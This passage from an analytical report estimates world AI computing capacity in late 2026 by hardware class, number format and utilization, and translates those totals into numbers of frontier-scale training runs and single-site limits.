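AI companies' shares also depend on the unit. Epoch AI attributes about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 to NVIDIA, but two-thirds of the computing capacity. NVIDIA's share would be even larger in FP64. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million AI chips and, by coincidence, about 20 million H100e, so the two counts are easy to confuse.

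### Operations in 100 days

These totals are speeds, so comparing them with training runs also requires a length of time. One hundred days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, is somewhat longer than the runs whose length developers have published. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, so a typical length from a few years ago would be too short.

The share of peak speed that a training program achieves also differs by class of hardware. For AI chips, the table uses 20 to 45 percent of the 16-bit peak, the range for large runs while the program is running. For TOP500 machines, it uses 15 to 35 percent, roughly the range between the training runs on LineShine and on CNIS. For ordinary servers, it uses a lower range of 10 to 25 percent because their memory is slower than that of LineShine's processors. This range is a guess, since nobody trains large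 models on such servers.

| Hardware, December 2026 | Peak, exaFLOP/s | Share achieved | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in operation (30 to 38 million H100e), 16-bit | 29,700 to 37,600 | 20% to 45% | 5 × 10^28 to 1.5 × 10^29 |
| Servers, FP32 only | 790 | 10% to 25% | 7 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^27 |
| Servers, a quarter with AMX, 16-bit | 3,750 | 10% to 25% | 3 × 10^27 to 8 × 10^27 |
| TOP500 machines, 16-bit | 110 to 420 | 15% to 35% | 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 |

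The highest figure for servers is less than a sixth of the lowest figure for AI chips. Including CPUs makes little difference to a total that describes training speed, but a large difference to one in FP32.

The ranges leave out time lost to failures. They also rest on the assumption that the 16-bit peak is the right base even for programs that run in FP8. If FP8 makes a developer's program a third faster, its throughput would be a third higher in the range, not twice as high.

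### The size of current frontier runs

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the most recent figure from a developer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026. He said Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

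Outside estimates are higher. An Epoch AI page lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The page may be out of date, because it also lists a data center with 700,000 H100e as the world's largest, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* had put the record at 1.5 million H100e by November 2026.

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 × 10^25 for Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, and labels both estimates speculative. For Opus 4 it considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 likely. It derives 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from remarks about the cost, and the range there is almost tenfold. (Epoch AI calls that estimate "low-precision", which describes its own confidence and has nothing to do with number formats.)

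Extrapolating from past growth gives much larger numbers. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would lead to a training run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, 17 months later. Epoch AI also projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Kaplan's statement gives reason to doubt that every leading developer has followed the trend, and You notes that data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025. Developers could still have trained larger models without releasing them. The best-supported figures range from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and an upper case of 5 × 10^27 is possible but undocumented.

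### World totals in training runs

For each total, dividing 100 days of computing by these run sizes gives the number of runs. The first five rows assume the stated speed is achieved, and only the last row uses a realistic training speed.

| Total and date | FLOP in 100 days | Runs of Grok 4's size | Runs of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500, HPL score, November 2026 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| CAICT, FP32, end of 2023 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 24 | 120 |
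| AI Impacts, GPUs in FP32, early 2023 | 3.4 × 10^28 | 68 | 340 |
| AI chips sold, 16-bit peak, December 2026 | 4.1 × 10^29 | 820 | 4,100 |
| AI chips sold, 8-bit peak, December 2026 | 8.2 × 10^29 | 1,640 | 8,200 |
| AI chips in operation at 20% to 45% of 16-bit peak | 5 × 10^28 to 1.5 × 10^29 | 100 to 290 | 510 to 1,460 |

Going by HPL scores, all the world's supercomputers together would need most of a year to train one Grok 4. The 8-bit peak of the world's AI chips would be enough for more than 1,600 such runs in 100 days. Realistic estimates of the world total are several hundred times the HPL figure and between one-sixteenth and one-sixth of the 8-bit peak.

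AI Impacts' total for 2023 is not far below the realistic range for 2026, but only because its errors offset each other. Including gaming cards that no developer could use for such a run raises the total, while rating AI chips at their slow FP32 speed lowers it. The total also covers a much smaller stock, which lowers it further.

At 20 to 45 percent of 16-bit peak, a run of Grok 4's size occupies between 130,000 and 290,000 H100s for 100 days, or 0.3 to 0.6 percent of the H100e sold by December 2026. A run of 10^26 needs a fifth as many chips. If the size of a run were the undocumented 5 × 10^27, the world total would fall to between 10 and 29 runs, so uncertainty about the size of frontier runs affects this ratio more than the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit formats.

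The number of runs is not a forecast. By You's estimate, the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's installed capacity at the end of 2025, and they also use their chips to serve customers. Final training runs are also a small share of research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of this went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

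### The tenfold cut in GATE

Economists who model AI need a starting figure for the world's computing power. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes earlier global figures by the researchers Steinhardt and Barnett and divides their theoretical capacity by ten. The model uses its stock of computing power to calculate how many tasks AI can do, so the starting figure affects all its later results.

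Whether a tenfold cut is reasonable depends on the number format used for the theoretical peak. Of all AI chips sold by December 2026, those in operation would sustain 5.9 × 10^21 to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s in training. A tenth of the 8-bit peak of all the chips sold is 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is within that range. A tenth of the 16-bit peak is 4.8 × 10^21, slightly below it. A tenth of the FP32 peak would be about 1.9 × 10^20, at least 30 times too low, because the FP32 peak already understates what AI chips can do.

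A single tenfold cut also treats all hardware alike. For an AI chip, low utilization and the delay before installation easily account for a tenfold reduction from the 8-bit peak, but a laptop that sits idle most of the day may need a far larger cut. Shiller (2026) similarly observes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that estimates of AI systems' cognitive work based on the number of basic operations depend heavily on the assumed utilization.

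In a growth model, an error in the starting stock can also make the forecast's dates wrong. When capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a forecast that mistakenly omitted the tenfold cut to the starting stock would reach any given level of computing power about two years and five months too early.

### Which choices matter most

The next table compares the effects of coverage, format, utilization and uncertainty about the stock. All rows except those on utilization and installation use the late-2025 figure of 20 million H100e.

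| Source of spread | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | TOP500 machines and AI chips, both by FP64 peak | 11 to 16 |
| Coverage | TOP500 machines and AI chips, both by 8-bit peak | 47 to 88 |
| Format | AI chips in FP64 and in 8-bit | 88 to 130 |
| Format | AI chips in FP32 and in 16-bit | 20 |
| Format | AI chips in 16-bit and in 8-bit | 2 |
| Utilization | 16-bit peak and achieved training speed | 2.2 to 5 |
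| Stock | Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals, top to bottom | about 2 |
| Stock | Chips sold and chips in operation, December 2026 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

The 8-bit peak of 20 million H100e is about 2,000 times the TOP500's combined HPL score. Coverage and number format explain most of this gap, but which of them is larger depends on the order of the calculation. Starting from the HPL score, moving to peak speed multiplies the total by 1.4, adding the missing AI chips in FP64 multiplies it by about 13, and changing the format to 8 bits multiplies it by about 100. If the analyst changes the format before adding the missing chips, the format factor is only 16 to 30 and the coverage factor is 47 to 88. The order matters because the TOP500 leaves out mainly the chips that are fastest in short formats.

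Including consumer hardware can also raise a count significantly. CAICT's 2021 white paper equates one exaFLOP/s with two million ordinary laptops. A billion such laptops would add 500 exaFLOP/s, which is about equal to the FP32 total for all the world's servers but only 2.5 percent of the 16-bit total for AI chips.

Utilization is the third-largest source of spread overall, and stock uncertainty is the smallest. For an analyst who has already decided to count AI chips in 16-bit or 8-bit operations, utilization becomes the largest remaining source, because peak and achieved speed differ by up to a factor of five. Choosing between the two formats changes the total by a factor of two, and adding every server raises the 16-bit total by less than 30 percent, even if all of them have AMX.

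Estimates of the total stock could be more uncertain than they look because chip sales are growing so fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Applying that rate to the total for the end of 2025 gives 60 million H100e by December 2026, a quarter more than the 48 million that 2.6-fold growth gives. Quoting a year-old total causes a larger error than choosing the wrong one of these two rates.

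### Scattered machines and a single run

A world total adds up the computing power of separate machines, whether or not they could train one model together. The realistic total of 5 × 10^28 to 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days would be spread across many independent runs. A single run of that size would need chips of different makes on several continents to exchange results constantly, and no developer has demonstrated anything close to that.

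The largest site gives a better idea of what one training run could use. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100e, which is about 3 percent of the H100e sold worldwide. At 20 to 45 percent of 16-bit peak, it could perform 2.6 × 10^27 to 5.8 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, or 5 to 12 times as many as training Grok 4 took.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites in September 2026. The remainder, more than half, is at smaller or untracked sites. The roughly 60 sites in Liang's article, including unfinished ones, average about 200,000 H100e each, roughly enough to complete one training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days.

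The limit on a single training run is rising quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. Training across several campuses can raise the limit further.
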